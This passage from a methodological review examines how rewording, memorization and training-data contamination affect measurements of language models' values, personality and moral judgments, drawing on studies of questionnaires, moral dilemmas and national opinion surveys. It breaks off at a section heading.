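Nobody seems to have published how much a model's answers to a value questionnaire vary across several equivalent rewordings of the same items. Song and colleagues rewrote the PVQ-40, but they also made its items less transparent, so their version can't be used to measure this. Other studies have measured how much answers vary when the text around an item changes.

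Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, paraphrased the instructions that accompany an item but left the item itself unchanged. Averaged across items, 88.8% of prompts produced the model's most common answer for value and opinion items, including some from the World Values Survey, compared with 93.8% for factual questions. When the researchers changed the order of the options, the average for value and opinion items fell to 32.8%. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, also found that answers to the World Values Survey varied with the prompt style and with the order and labels of the options, for all three methods they used to read the answers.

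Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this variation with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions of the kind asked in the World Values Survey, with 30 versions of the opening instructions. The versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". For each model and question, they calculated

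noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If a model's answers vary by 0.3 points between runs and 0.9 between prompts, and the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise somewhat, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. Still, a change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries, whereas Qwen2.5 3B hardly moved.

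Averages over many items are steadier than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found 35 pairs of items that appear word for word in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. The models' individual answers varied between the two questionnaires, but their averages over the items correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. A rewording test should therefore use whole questionnaires rather than a few striking examples.

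Rankings of models may also be steadier than their scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models with two-option scenarios. Changing the framing moved scores by more than 20% of the scale but left the order of the models much the same. If rewording a questionnaire lowered every model's benevolence score by half a point, comparisons between models would hardly be affected, but comparisons of models with people could lead to the wrong conclusion.

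### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues instead changed the meaning of 30 published moral scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". A model should change its rating if it responds to the meaning of a scenario rather than to its familiar wording.

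On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the original and reworded scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. People rated the original beard scenario −2.94 and the reworded one 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. Across all scenarios, ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.54 for people.

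GPT-4o-mini may have ignored the small changes because it had memorized judgments of the published scenarios, or because it generally rates the overall impression and overlooks one odd word. It may also have taken the changes for typing errors, although the prompt stated that they were not. Schroeder and colleagues would have needed unpublished scenarios with the same kind of small change to separate these explanations. If GPT-4o-mini had ignored those changes too, memory could not be the reason.

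The model did respond to some changes. When a man set traps for rats instead of stray cats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings shifted by 1.18 points on average, nearly three times as much as GPT-4o-mini's. All the models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may well be more sensitive to such changes.

### Famous and obscure instruments

Researchers can separate the effect of memory from ordinary sensitivity to wording by rewording two questionnaires, one that probably appears many times in the training data and one that hardly appears there, and comparing how much the model's answers change. Sensitivity to wording affects the answers to both, but only the first questionnaire has much memorized wording to replace, so its answers should change more if memory matters.

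The Big Five Inventory is a good choice for the famous one, since GPT-5 and several other models can recall many of its items. The obscure one could be a 44-item questionnaire about the same five traits from an unpublished thesis. For each item, the researcher averages the model's answers over many runs, does the same for the reworded item, and takes the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, because nobody can predict in which direction memory would push the answer. Suppose the results are as follows:

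| Questionnaire | Average shift from original to first rewording | Average shift from first to second rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Obscure | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The first column gives the basic estimate:

0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 points

This looks like the effect of familiar wording. But the second column, which compares two new wordings, suggests another explanation. The famous items shift more than the obscure ones even when neither version is familiar, perhaps because they are very short. Subtracting this sensitivity from both questionnaires leaves

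(0.50 − 0.45) − (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.03 points

Memory of the wording would then explain very little.

The difference of 0.20 points could also be due to chance. If the shifts of individual items have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the basic estimate is 0.7 × √(1/44 + 1/44), or about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.49, which includes zero. To detect a 0.20-point difference reliably, the researcher would need well over 100 items in each questionnaire, or would have to combine several pairs of questionnaires.

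The two questionnaires also have to start with similar average scores. If the famous items average 4.9 out of 5, they can hardly move up, whereas items that average 3 can move either way. Both sets should be reworded equally thoroughly, and people should answer all the versions too, to check whether one set changed more in meaning. A recall test can help confirm that the model hasn't memorized the obscure items.

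Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias towards desirable answers may not occur for constructs that are rarer in training data. An obscure questionnaire about extraversion would not test this, because extraversion is a famous trait. Comparing it with a well-known extraversion questionnaire would keep recognition roughly equal and isolate the effect of familiar wording. To test the suspicion, researchers would need a construct that people seldom write about but whose desirable end is just as obvious.

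No published study seems to have made either comparison with a values questionnaire. A difference close to zero could also be an underestimate, because a famous questionnaire is more likely to have reworded copies in the training data, and the new version may resemble them more than the researcher thinks.

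## Newly written items and dilemmas

Researchers can write an item with new content instead of rewording a published one, so that the training data cannot already contain an answer to it. The new item has to match the published one in every way except that it is absent from the training data.

### When two forms are equivalent

Two forms of a questionnaire are equivalent if it makes no difference which one a person takes. They have to measure the same construct, use the same answer format, contain the same share of reverse-keyed items and be equally difficult. Since a value item has no right answer, its difficulty is how hard it is to agree with. Most people who favour equality would agree that a cleaner and a company director should wait equally long for a hospital bed, but far fewer would agree that the two should earn the same salary. Both statements are about equality, but people would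 score lower on a form full of statements like the second.

Nobody can establish this by reading the items. Researchers have to give both forms to the same people, with half of them starting on each form, and check that the averages match and that people who score high on one form also score high on the other. Short scales are noisy, which lowers the correlation between two forms even when they measure the same thing. A standard correction is

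corrected correlation = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where r is the observed correlation and α₁ and α₂ are the Cronbach's alphas of the two forms. Suppose the published and the new items for one value correlate at only 0.50, and both sets have an alpha of 0.57, the average for the PVQ-21. The corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.57, or 0.88, so the two sets measure nearly the same thing.

The human answers also show how large a gap to expect without memorization. Suppose people average 4.8 on the published form and 4.4 on the new one, while a model averages 5.6 and 4.9. The model's gap is 0.7 points, but people have a gap of 0.4 without having memorized anything. The remaining 0.3 points could come from memorization or from anything else that affects models and not people. Without the human figures, the whole 0.7 could be due to the new items being harder to agree with.

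### Four new dilemmas for the Defining Issues Test

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at such a comparison in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. They gave seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, five moral dilemmas from the original DIT and four that they had written to cover more cultures and rule out contamination. All seven models are long out of date, so the study is mainly of interest for its method.

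In the published dilemmas, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, a school principal considers stopping a student newspaper, students consider occupying a building to protest the Vietnam War, an employer called Webster considers hiring a minority applicant in a prejudiced town, and someone must decide whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since lived an exemplary life. The researchers left out the sixth original dilemma, about a doctor and a suffering patient, because most models would not answer it.

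The new dilemmas are about Timmy, a software engineer who must choose between officiating at his best friend's wedding and fixing an urgent security bug; Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a home among strict vegetarians if he hides that he eats meat; Monica, who did most of the work on a paper but whose sick friend wants to be first author; and Auroria, a country that could share its clean energy technology with a poor and hostile neighbour.

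The new dilemmas follow the DIT's format, with 12 statements to rate and four of them to rank. Because the order of a list can affect a model's answers, the researchers used eight orders of the statements and all six orders of the three possible decisions, for 48 prompts per dilemma.

The score depends on a theory by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which moral reasoning develops through six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. The P-score measures how highly a respondent ranks statements from stages 5 and 6:

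P = 10 × (4s₁ + 3s₂ + 2s₃ + s₄)

Here s₁ is 1 if the top-ranked statement belongs to stage 5 or 6 and 0 otherwise, and s₂, s₃ and s₄ are defined the same way for the next three. In Tanmay and colleagues' example, a model ranks statements 12, 7, 3 and 9 highest, in that order, and only 12 and 3 belong to those stages. Its score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

A respondent who ranks statements at random gets 100 × k/12 on average, where k is the number of stage 5 and 6 statements. The Heinz, newspaper and prisoner dilemmas each have three such statements, which gives 25. The other six dilemmas each have four, which gives 33.3. Even a random respondent therefore averages a little higher on the new dilemmas.

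Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, report three of the models' scores on each dilemma. The English averages match those of the first study almost exactly, so the scores probably come from the same answers rather than from a replication.

| Dilemma | Chance | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
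| Heinz (published) | 25.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 64.0 |
| Newspaper (published) | 25.0 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| Prisoner (published) | 25.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 30.7 |
| Student (published) | 33.3 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Webster (published) | 33.3 | 22.1 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
| Timmy (new) | 33.3 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Rajesh (new) | 33.3 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 41.2 |
| Monica (new) | 33.3 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Auroria (new) | 33.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
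| Average, published | 28.3 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 55.6 |
| Average, new | 33.3 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 55.8 |

ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat scored much lower on the published dilemmas than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored about the same on both. If memory of the published dilemmas raised the P-score, the models should have scored higher on them. After subtracting the chance scores, GPT-4 scores about 5 points higher on the published dilemmas, but the other two models still score 14 and 19 points higher on the new ones.

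The averages also hide large differences within each set. All the models did poorly on Prisoner and Webster, which are published. Tanmay and colleagues write that no model beat chance on them, although GPT-4's averages are about 6 points above chance. Most models did well on Timmy, which is new. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 41.2 on Rajesh, at least 20 points below the other two.

None of this proves that the models had no memory of the published dilemmas, because nobody gave the new ones to people. The four researchers each wrote one dilemma. They assigned the statements to Kohlberg's stages themselves, and discussed or rewrote any they disagreed on. That is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show that the new dilemmas are as hard as the old ones. Timmy's dilemma may well be easier. One of its statements is about whether he should follow his "conscience and moral values of honesty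 and integrity", while others are about a bonus or gifts from the friend. A model could probably score well by picking the statements that sound noblest.

Mixing old and new dilemmas also affects the study's best-known conclusion, which compares models with people. The human norms for the DIT, which come from the published dilemmas, are 40 to 46 for average adults and college students and 53 to 63 for graduate students. ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat score just under 40 on the published dilemmas alone, and they score above the average adult only when the new ones are included. GPT-4 scores like a graduate student with or without the new dilemmas.

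### The same dilemmas in other languages

Khandelwal and colleagues mainly wanted to compare languages. They machine-translated all nine dilemmas and had native speakers check the versions they used. Memory of an English text should be less useful in translation, so a model that relied on it should lose more points on the published dilemmas than on the new ones when both are translated. The researchers did not make this comparison, but their table contains the scores needed for it. The translated scores below are averages over Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.

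| Model | Published, English | Published, translated | New, English | New, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 37.0 | 58.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 38.4 | 28.9 | 62.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

GPT-4 lost 9 points on the published dilemmas and gained 1 on the new ones, as we would expect if it had memorized the English text. Only GPT-4 showed this pattern, since the other two models lost more on the new dilemmas than on the published ones.

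About three quarters of GPT-4's drop in score comes from two dilemmas, Heinz and Student. Of the five dilemmas, Heinz is the one a model is most likely to have memorized, because it was Kohlberg's standard example and psychology textbooks use it to explain his stages. A model trained on those textbooks could have learned which considerations count as advanced. But GPT-4 kept nearly its full score on Heinz in Spanish (60.3) and lost almost half of it in Chinese (34.3). A clumsy translation of a few statements could also cause such a drop. The memorization explanation is worth testing with newer models and more dilemmas, but this evidence is not enough to conclude that GPT-4 had memorized the test.

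### The trolley problem with aircraft

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) presented a software package for giving questionnaires to models, with demonstrations that included a test for contamination. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Few dilemmas have had more verdicts published about them. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) traces the problem to articles by the philosophers Philippa Foot in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1984, and explains that philosophers value such cases because the main moral theories disagree about them.

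The researchers wrote three versions of the trolley dilemma. The classic version follows Thomson's text and asks whether it is morally permissible to turn the trolley. The decision version tells almost the same story but asks the model to choose between doing nothing and turning the trolley. In the aircraft version, an air traffic controller has cleared a light aircraft carrying only its pilot for an emergency landing when a plane carrying five people asks for the same runway. The controller can do nothing or revoke the first clearance, and whichever plane does not land will crash. Each model gave 750 responses, answering as people with various names. The table shows how often some of the 15 models approved of intervening or chose to intervene.

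| Model | Classic | Decision | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

Differences between the first two columns are poor evidence that a model has memorized the story, since the story barely changes. The question changes, however, and a person can consistently think an act is wrong and still admit they would do it. The order of the options also changes, with the option in favour of intervening first in the classic version and second in the other two. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% on the classic version and 0% on the others. Memorization could still contribute if a model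 has learned a standard answer to the permissibility question in particular.

Memorization is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the decision and aircraft versions, which use the same kind of question and option order. A model that had learned the usual answer to trolley problems, to save the five, might be less sure about aircraft. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B fit this description, as their rates of intervention were 25 and 54 percentage points lower in the aircraft version. However, only 4 of the 15 models intervened less often in that version, while 7 intervened more often and 4 intervened every time in both.

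Schelb and colleagues describe the aircraft version as equivalent to the trolley problem, which is doubtful. To intervene, the controller has to take back a permission that somebody is relying on, while the trolley driver has promised nothing. This could make a careful respondent less willing to intervene in the aircraft version. But the controller only withholds the runway, whereas the driver steers a vehicle into a man, which could make the respondent more willing. The study has no human answers to the aircraft version, so nobody knows whether people would also intervene less often.

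Changing one thing at a time could show what caused GPT-4o's drop. A fourth version could keep the trolley but add a promise from the driver to the lone workman that his track would stay clear. If GPT-4o turned the trolley less often after such a promise, the drop with aircraft would probably come from the broken commitment. If it still turned the trolley every time, unfamiliarity would become a more plausible explanation.

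The results for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, which approved every time, are also inconclusive. The models may apply a general rule about saving more lives, or they may match the aircraft story to the trolley problem and give the answer they learned for it. Their approval rate is also already 100%, so memorization could not raise it.

### Scenarios written for language models

Other researchers have stopped using famous dilemmas. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as one about whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

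Scherrer and colleagues did not choose scenarios in order to avoid memorized answers. Their reasons were that questionnaires about traits assume a respondent with agency, which a model may not have, and that scenarios resemble the situations in which users ask models for advice. But their way of asking solves one of the problems with the trolley test. They put every scenario to the model in three question formats and both orders of the actions, and averaged the results:

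p(action) = average over the six forms of (share of responses that choose the action)

If a model chooses an action in 90%, 80% and 100% of responses when the action is listed first, and in 30%, 40% and 20% when it is listed second, the average is 60%. That could look like mild approval, although the model mostly chooses whichever option is listed first. The researchers therefore also report how consistent each model is across the six forms. Most of their 28 models chose the sensible action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

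Sauter and Schirmer (2026) later used MoralChoice in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, and one of their stated reasons was to avoid memorized answers. Its dilemmas are novel, unlike trolley and lifeboat problems, which people have discussed widely online. They took 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. In one scenario, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. A variation can spell out the benefit of breaking the rule against killing, describe the victims' suffering, or turn the hostages into the respondent's own family.

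This makes it possible to compare public scenarios with new variations, although the researchers had a different purpose. A model that had memorized a fixed answer to the public scenario might repeat it even when the circumstances changed. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer also had 132 people judge 20 of the scenarios, showing each person only one version of each. People's answers shifted by 8 points when the benefit was explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the victims were close to them. The models therefore responded to the changes about as much as people did, which counts against fixed answers. The match was looser for individual scenarios, where the correlation between GPT-4o mini's shifts and people's ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of variation.

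Other researchers generate their scenarios automatically. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, described in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by having Claude Opus 4.6 produce moral themes and GPT-5.4 turn them into 4,532 short stories. An automatic check rejected 318, and the researchers selected 1,000 of the rest to cover all combinations of moral concern and social setting. They then added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat histories, and tested whether eight models still identified the same morally relevant features.

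A model that writes thousands of dilemmas will probably draw on dilemmas in its training data, so the stories may have old plots even though their sentences are new. Another model trained on similar text may recognize those plots.

None of these three studies compares its new scenarios with famous ones. Sauter and Schirmer compare each scenario with variations of it, and Kilov and colleagues compare clean stories with cluttered ones. The three studies can therefore show how models handle less familiar dilemmas, but not whether familiarity would have changed the answers. *MoCa* (2023), which compares models with people, could supply the familiar dilemmas, because its team copied its moral dilemmas from published papers. Researchers would have to match each one with a new dilemma about the same conflict, with the same number of people at risk and the same degree of personal involvement, and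 give both to people.

### How new items become old

Newly written items stop being new once they are published. Tanmay and colleagues had to buy the official versions of the DIT dilemmas, which are still for sale, but they printed all four of their own dilemmas in full, with the 12 statements for each, so anyone can now read them for free. When Khandelwal and colleagues needed an example to print in 2024, they used Timmy's dilemma, from the new set, because they could not share the DIT originals. Repeating the comparison on a 2026 model would no longer compare unseen dilemmas with familiar ones.

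MoralChoice is no longer new either. Its creators put the whole dataset online in 2023, including the answers of 28 models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used it as one of its tests and reprinted some of the scenarios, including one about a driver who has hit a deer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used it again. Sauter and Schirmer called the MoralChoice dilemmas novel about three years after they became public, and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The dilemmas are less famous than the trolley problem, but the newer models may well have trained on them.

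Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models tend to follow moral rules more firmly than older ones, whereas Scherrer and colleagues had found that models were mostly uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Contamination by the earlier models' answers probably doesn't explain the difference, because training on those mostly uncertain answers would have made the newer models uncertain too. Changes in how developers train their models are a better explanation. The selection of scenarios also contributed, since Sauter and Schirmer kept only those in which exactly one action broke the rule.

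Whether an item is new depends on the model's training cutoff, so a study should report that date along with the item's publication date. To test whether exposure to published items affects answers, researchers could give the same items to models with training cutoffs before and after publication, along with a second set that has stayed private. If only the answers to the public set change, exposure is a likely cause.

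If items are kept private, other researchers can't check the test, and anyone who sends an item to a commercial model also sends it to the company. A compromise, which exam boards already use, is to write a large pool of items, test them all on people once, and release a small part with each study. Generating new items from a public procedure is easier, but each batch needs its own human data before researchers can treat it as equivalent to the last.

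Test items spread easily. Schelb and colleagues, for example, printed every prompt in an appendix to make their study reproducible. The appendix includes the aircraft dilemma, which was new until then, and another copy of all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, which had already been published elsewhere.

### Held-out items are not always unseen

Machine-learning researchers often hold some items out of their training data and test the model on them to see whether it can apply what it learned to other items. But when researchers start from a model that somebody else pretrained, the held-out items may still be in the pretraining text.

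Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained small additions to two models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, so that the models answer personality questionnaires like a person with given Big Five scores. The aim is to let researchers try out new questionnaires on artificial respondents. The training data were 15,775 people's answers to 30 of the 50 items in the IPIP-50, a public inventory. Milano and Marocco then tested the models on the other 20 items and on the BFI-2, the 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory.

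They tested whether the artificial answers fall into the same five traits as human answers. For each trait, they compared how strongly each item was linked to the trait in the artificial and human answers, using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which has the same formula as cosine similarity. The coefficient reached 0.85 for Qwen and 0.87 for Llama on the 20 held-out items, and about 0.80 for both on the BFI-2. Comparing two halves of a human sample gave 0.98 or more on both sets of items.

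Milano and Marocco conclude that the BFI-2 result "rules out item memorization" because the BFI-2's items share no text with the training items. This holds for the training they did themselves, but the models could have memorized the items before that. The BFI-2 came out in 2017, its items and scoring key are on a public university website, and both models date from 2024. The two BFI-2 items the researchers quote as examples, "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be quiet", have the same wording in the original inventory from the 1990s.

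Their controls show that pretraining contributed a lot. Without additional training, Qwen's congruence on the BFI-2 was 0.61 to 0.63 when the prompt described a person's traits, and 0.23 with no description. When the researchers replaced the language model with a small network that received only a numerical summary of each item's meaning, congruence fell to 0.28. They attribute the difference to the language model's pretrained knowledge of meaning. That knowledge could include the BFI-2 itself, and the experiment cannot separate knowledge of the questionnaire from general knowledge of meaning.

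The models could produce this result just by recognizing what transparent items measure. Word-for-word memory is probably not the main explanation, since these models are small and even much larger Llama models recited the older inventory badly.

The same doubt applies to the study's last test, which used four questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. Milano and Marocco call these "never-seen", and the artificial respondents reproduced several known links, such as the one between conscientiousness and grit. But the self-esteem scale dates from 1965, and psychologists had already published the links. A newly written inventory, with answers from people who have also taken the BFI-2, would be a fairer test, and the rest of the method could stay the same.

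## National surveys whose results are published

The main risk with a national opinion survey is that the model has learned the results from its training data, since newspapers and research articles repeat the best-known figures for years. How much this matters depends on what the researcher is using the model for.

### Stating, imitating and answering

Suppose that 60% of Americans agree with a statement, and that the country is half Democrats, 85% of whom agree, and half Republicans, 35% of whom agree.

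If a researcher asks the model what share of Americans agree with a survey item, there is a right answer, and the model can give it by recalling the published figure. The answer will be wrong only if the model recalls the figure incorrectly or the figure is out of date.

Researchers who want a model to imitate Americans usually describe one person at a time in the prompt and add up the answers. The model answers without access to the total, and the 60% figure doesn't indicate which people should agree. The breakdown by party is more useful, but it can also mislead. If the model gave each person the most common answer in their party, every Democrat would agree and every Republican would disagree. The national total would be 50%, close to the actual 60%, but the gap between the parties would be 100 points instead of 50.

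In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center test, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Song and colleagues' personas also exaggerated group differences. Memorized tables of published results could contribute to the exaggeration, but so could ordinary stereotypes.

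If the researcher wants the model's own answer, memory of the 60% figure might have no effect, or it might lead the model to agree in 60% of runs, or in all of them because agreement is the majority view. This is a problem for studies that compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries, because a model that reproduced American percentages from memory would appear to share American opinions.

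Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) cite earlier work in which a model's match with a group's opinions depended on whether researchers used token probabilities, sampled answers or a distribution that the model stated. In their follow-up to the Lithuanian study, they tested models that return a probability for every point on the scale. These probabilities predicted individual people's answers less well than the answer frequencies of the other respondents did, so memorizing those frequencies would have been enough to outperform every one of these models without knowing anything about the individuals.

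### What a fair test has to rule out

Researchers estimate how well a model would predict the answers to a new question by testing it on questions whose results they already have. The test is fair only if the model's training data contained neither those results nor any text that reveals them. This is the no-leakage condition.

Researchers can try to avoid contamination by using answers that pollsters collected after the training cutoff. But surveys repeat the same questions for decades, and many opinions hardly change, so a model can predict many of the new results from the old ones. Researchers can also ask new questions, although pollsters have usually asked something similar. A third option is to use studies whose results were unpublished at the cutoff, but the people who ran them may have described them in talks or drafts, and the press may have covered them.

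Leakage from old results is sometimes acceptable. A forecaster predicting next year's poll result can reasonably use last year's. But if the aim is to find out whether a model can replace a survey that nobody has run, a success that depends on earlier surveys isn't evidence that it can.

### Missing years and unasked questions in the General Social Survey

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) used the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. It reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

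In Kim and Lee's system, a language model called Alpaca-7B turns the text of a question into a list of numbers. Two more lists, one for the respondent and one for the year, start out random, and training on the survey answers adjusts them. A small network combines the three lists and outputs the probability that the respondent agreed with the question that year. Kim and Lee trained everything except Alpaca-7B.

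They then hid part of the data and had the system predict it. The missing-years task hid all the answers to a question in some years, while the unasked-question task hid the question in every year. The AUC measures how well the system separates "agree" from "disagree" answers (guessing gives 0.5).

| | Missing years | Unasked questions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for individual answers | 0.862 | 0.701 |
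| Correlation between predicted and real national percentages | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Predicted percentages within 5 points of the real ones | 73.6% | 17.5% |

Most of the accuracy of Kim and Lee's system in predicting results for missing years comes from the answers from other years. A simple trend line missed the national percentage by an average of 3.0 points on questions with at least two other years of data, while their system missed by 3.8 points across all questions. The system is more useful when the survey asked a question in only one other year, because a trend line can't be fitted to a single point. Its error on those questions was 5.1 points.

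Like Milano and Marocco's held-out items, the "unasked" questions were absent only from the fine-tuning data. The General Social Survey did ask them, often decades ago, so the published results may well have been in Alpaca's pretraining text. If so, they helped very little. But this isn't a good test of what language models have memorized, because Alpaca only encodes the question. It doesn't receive the year or the respondent, or produce an answer.

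The same design makes the missing-years results more convincing. For years in which the General Social Survey did not ask a question, Kim and Lee compared the predictions with polls by other organizations. The correlation was 0.79, nearly as high as the 0.82 between the survey's own results and such polls. Alpaca's training data may have included reports of those polls, but the model could hardly have reproduced the figure for a particular year, such as 1996, without any indication of the year.

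Kim and Lee also tested unaided prediction by giving GPT-4o a description of a person from the 2018 survey and asking it to choose that person's answer. In the best version, the description included the person's answers to the ten questions most closely related to the target. On unasked questions, GPT-4o was right 70.3% of the time and the fine-tuned system 67.2%. The fine-tuned system did better than GPT-4o on missing years, where it was right 72.3% of the time, so its advantage disappeared when it had no earlier answers to the same question. However, no question was strictly unasked for GPT-4o, because the 2018 results were public years before its release.

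Kim and Lee checked for leakage using the 2021 wave. They argue that the models' pretraining text, which dates from September 2021 or earlier, could not have included people's answers from that wave. Accuracy was no lower in 2021 than in other years, which they found reassuring. But many of the 2021 questions were repeats, so a system that benefited from published results could have used those from 2018 without a drop in accuracy.

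### How far old answers go

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, used old answers openly, as one half of a prediction. Their data come from waves 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey. For each of 2,077 American and 2,001 Chinese respondents in wave 7, they had GPT-4o answer as a person with the same age, education, income and so on. They also took the answer of a demographically similar person from wave 6. The final prediction is a weighted average:

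M = hH + (1 − h)L

H is the old human answer, L is GPT-4o's answer and h is the weight of the old answer. The weights that gave the smallest error on 14 questions were 0.23 for the United States and 0.31 for China. The researchers then applied these weights to six other questions, about gender roles and family.

The combined prediction was closer to the real average than GPT-4o's own prediction in 11 of 12 comparisons. For China, the old answers alone were more accurate than the combination on all six questions. One question is about whether men make better business executives than women. The Chinese average, on a four-point scale, was 2.674 in wave 6 and 2.675 in wave 7. A model that repeated a memorized wave 6 average, with no other information about China, would have predicted the wave 7 average almost perfectly.

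The six questions were new only in that the researchers had not used them to set the weights. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the survey questions. The results of both waves were public before the model's release in 2024.

Even so, GPT-4o does not seem to have used those results. Its simulated Chinese respondents averaged 3.419 on the question about executives. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, they averaged 5.675 on a ten-point scale, while the real average was 2.341 and the wave 6 average was 2.501. For theft and bribery, every simulated American chose the lowest point on the scale, "never justifiable", although real Americans' answers varied. These errors look more like a tendency to give approved answers than recall of published results. GPT-4o might still be able to give the published averages if a researcher asked for them directly.

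### A question whose answer changed

A date test is most informative when public opinion has moved. In the same data, American acceptance of divorce rose from 5.66 in wave 6 to 6.64 in wave 7, where 1 means never justifiable and 10 means always justifiable. (The first figure is for wave 6 respondents matched to the wave 7 sample, so the published average may differ a little.)

A model with a training cutoff at the end of 2016 could have trained on the wave 6 results but not on those of wave 7, which began in 2017. Suppose such a model relies entirely on its memory of wave 6.

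| Task | What the model would produce | Compared with wave 7 |
|---|---|---|
| State the American average | 5.7 | About 1 point too low |
| Answer as 2,000 Americans | An average of about 5.7 | About 1 point too low |
| Give its own answer | Perhaps a 5 or a 6, if memory affects it at all | No correct answer to compare with |

In the first task, the model's only mistake is presenting an old figure as current, which it could avoid by giving the year. In the last task, a change in American opinion is no reason for the model to change its own answer.

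For the imitation task, a researcher can calculate how far the simulated average has moved from the old result towards the new one:

(simulated average − old average) / (new average − old average)

A model that repeats the old result scores 0, and an accurate one scores 1. If the simulated Americans average 6.0, the score is (6.0 − 5.66) / (6.64 − 5.66), or about 0.35, which suggests that the model's answers are biased towards the old figure.

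A score near 1 is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's simulated Americans averaged 6.94 on divorce, for a score of 1.31. GPT-4o also overstated American acceptance of homosexuality, at 8.05 against a real average of 6.57, and seems to give liberal answers to such questions generally. An older model with the same leaning could produce an average close to 6.64 without any information about the change in opinion. To rule this out, researchers also need questions on which opinion became more conservative.

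Memory can also produce the right answer when opinion on a question has changed. A model that has memorized the results of several earlier waves could extend the trend, and Kim and Lee's trend lines show how well that can work. A sudden reversal of opinion after the training cutoff would be a better test than a steady rise. The formula is useless for questions like the Chinese one about executives, because the old and new averages are practically the same.

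### Predicting one person's answers in Taiwan

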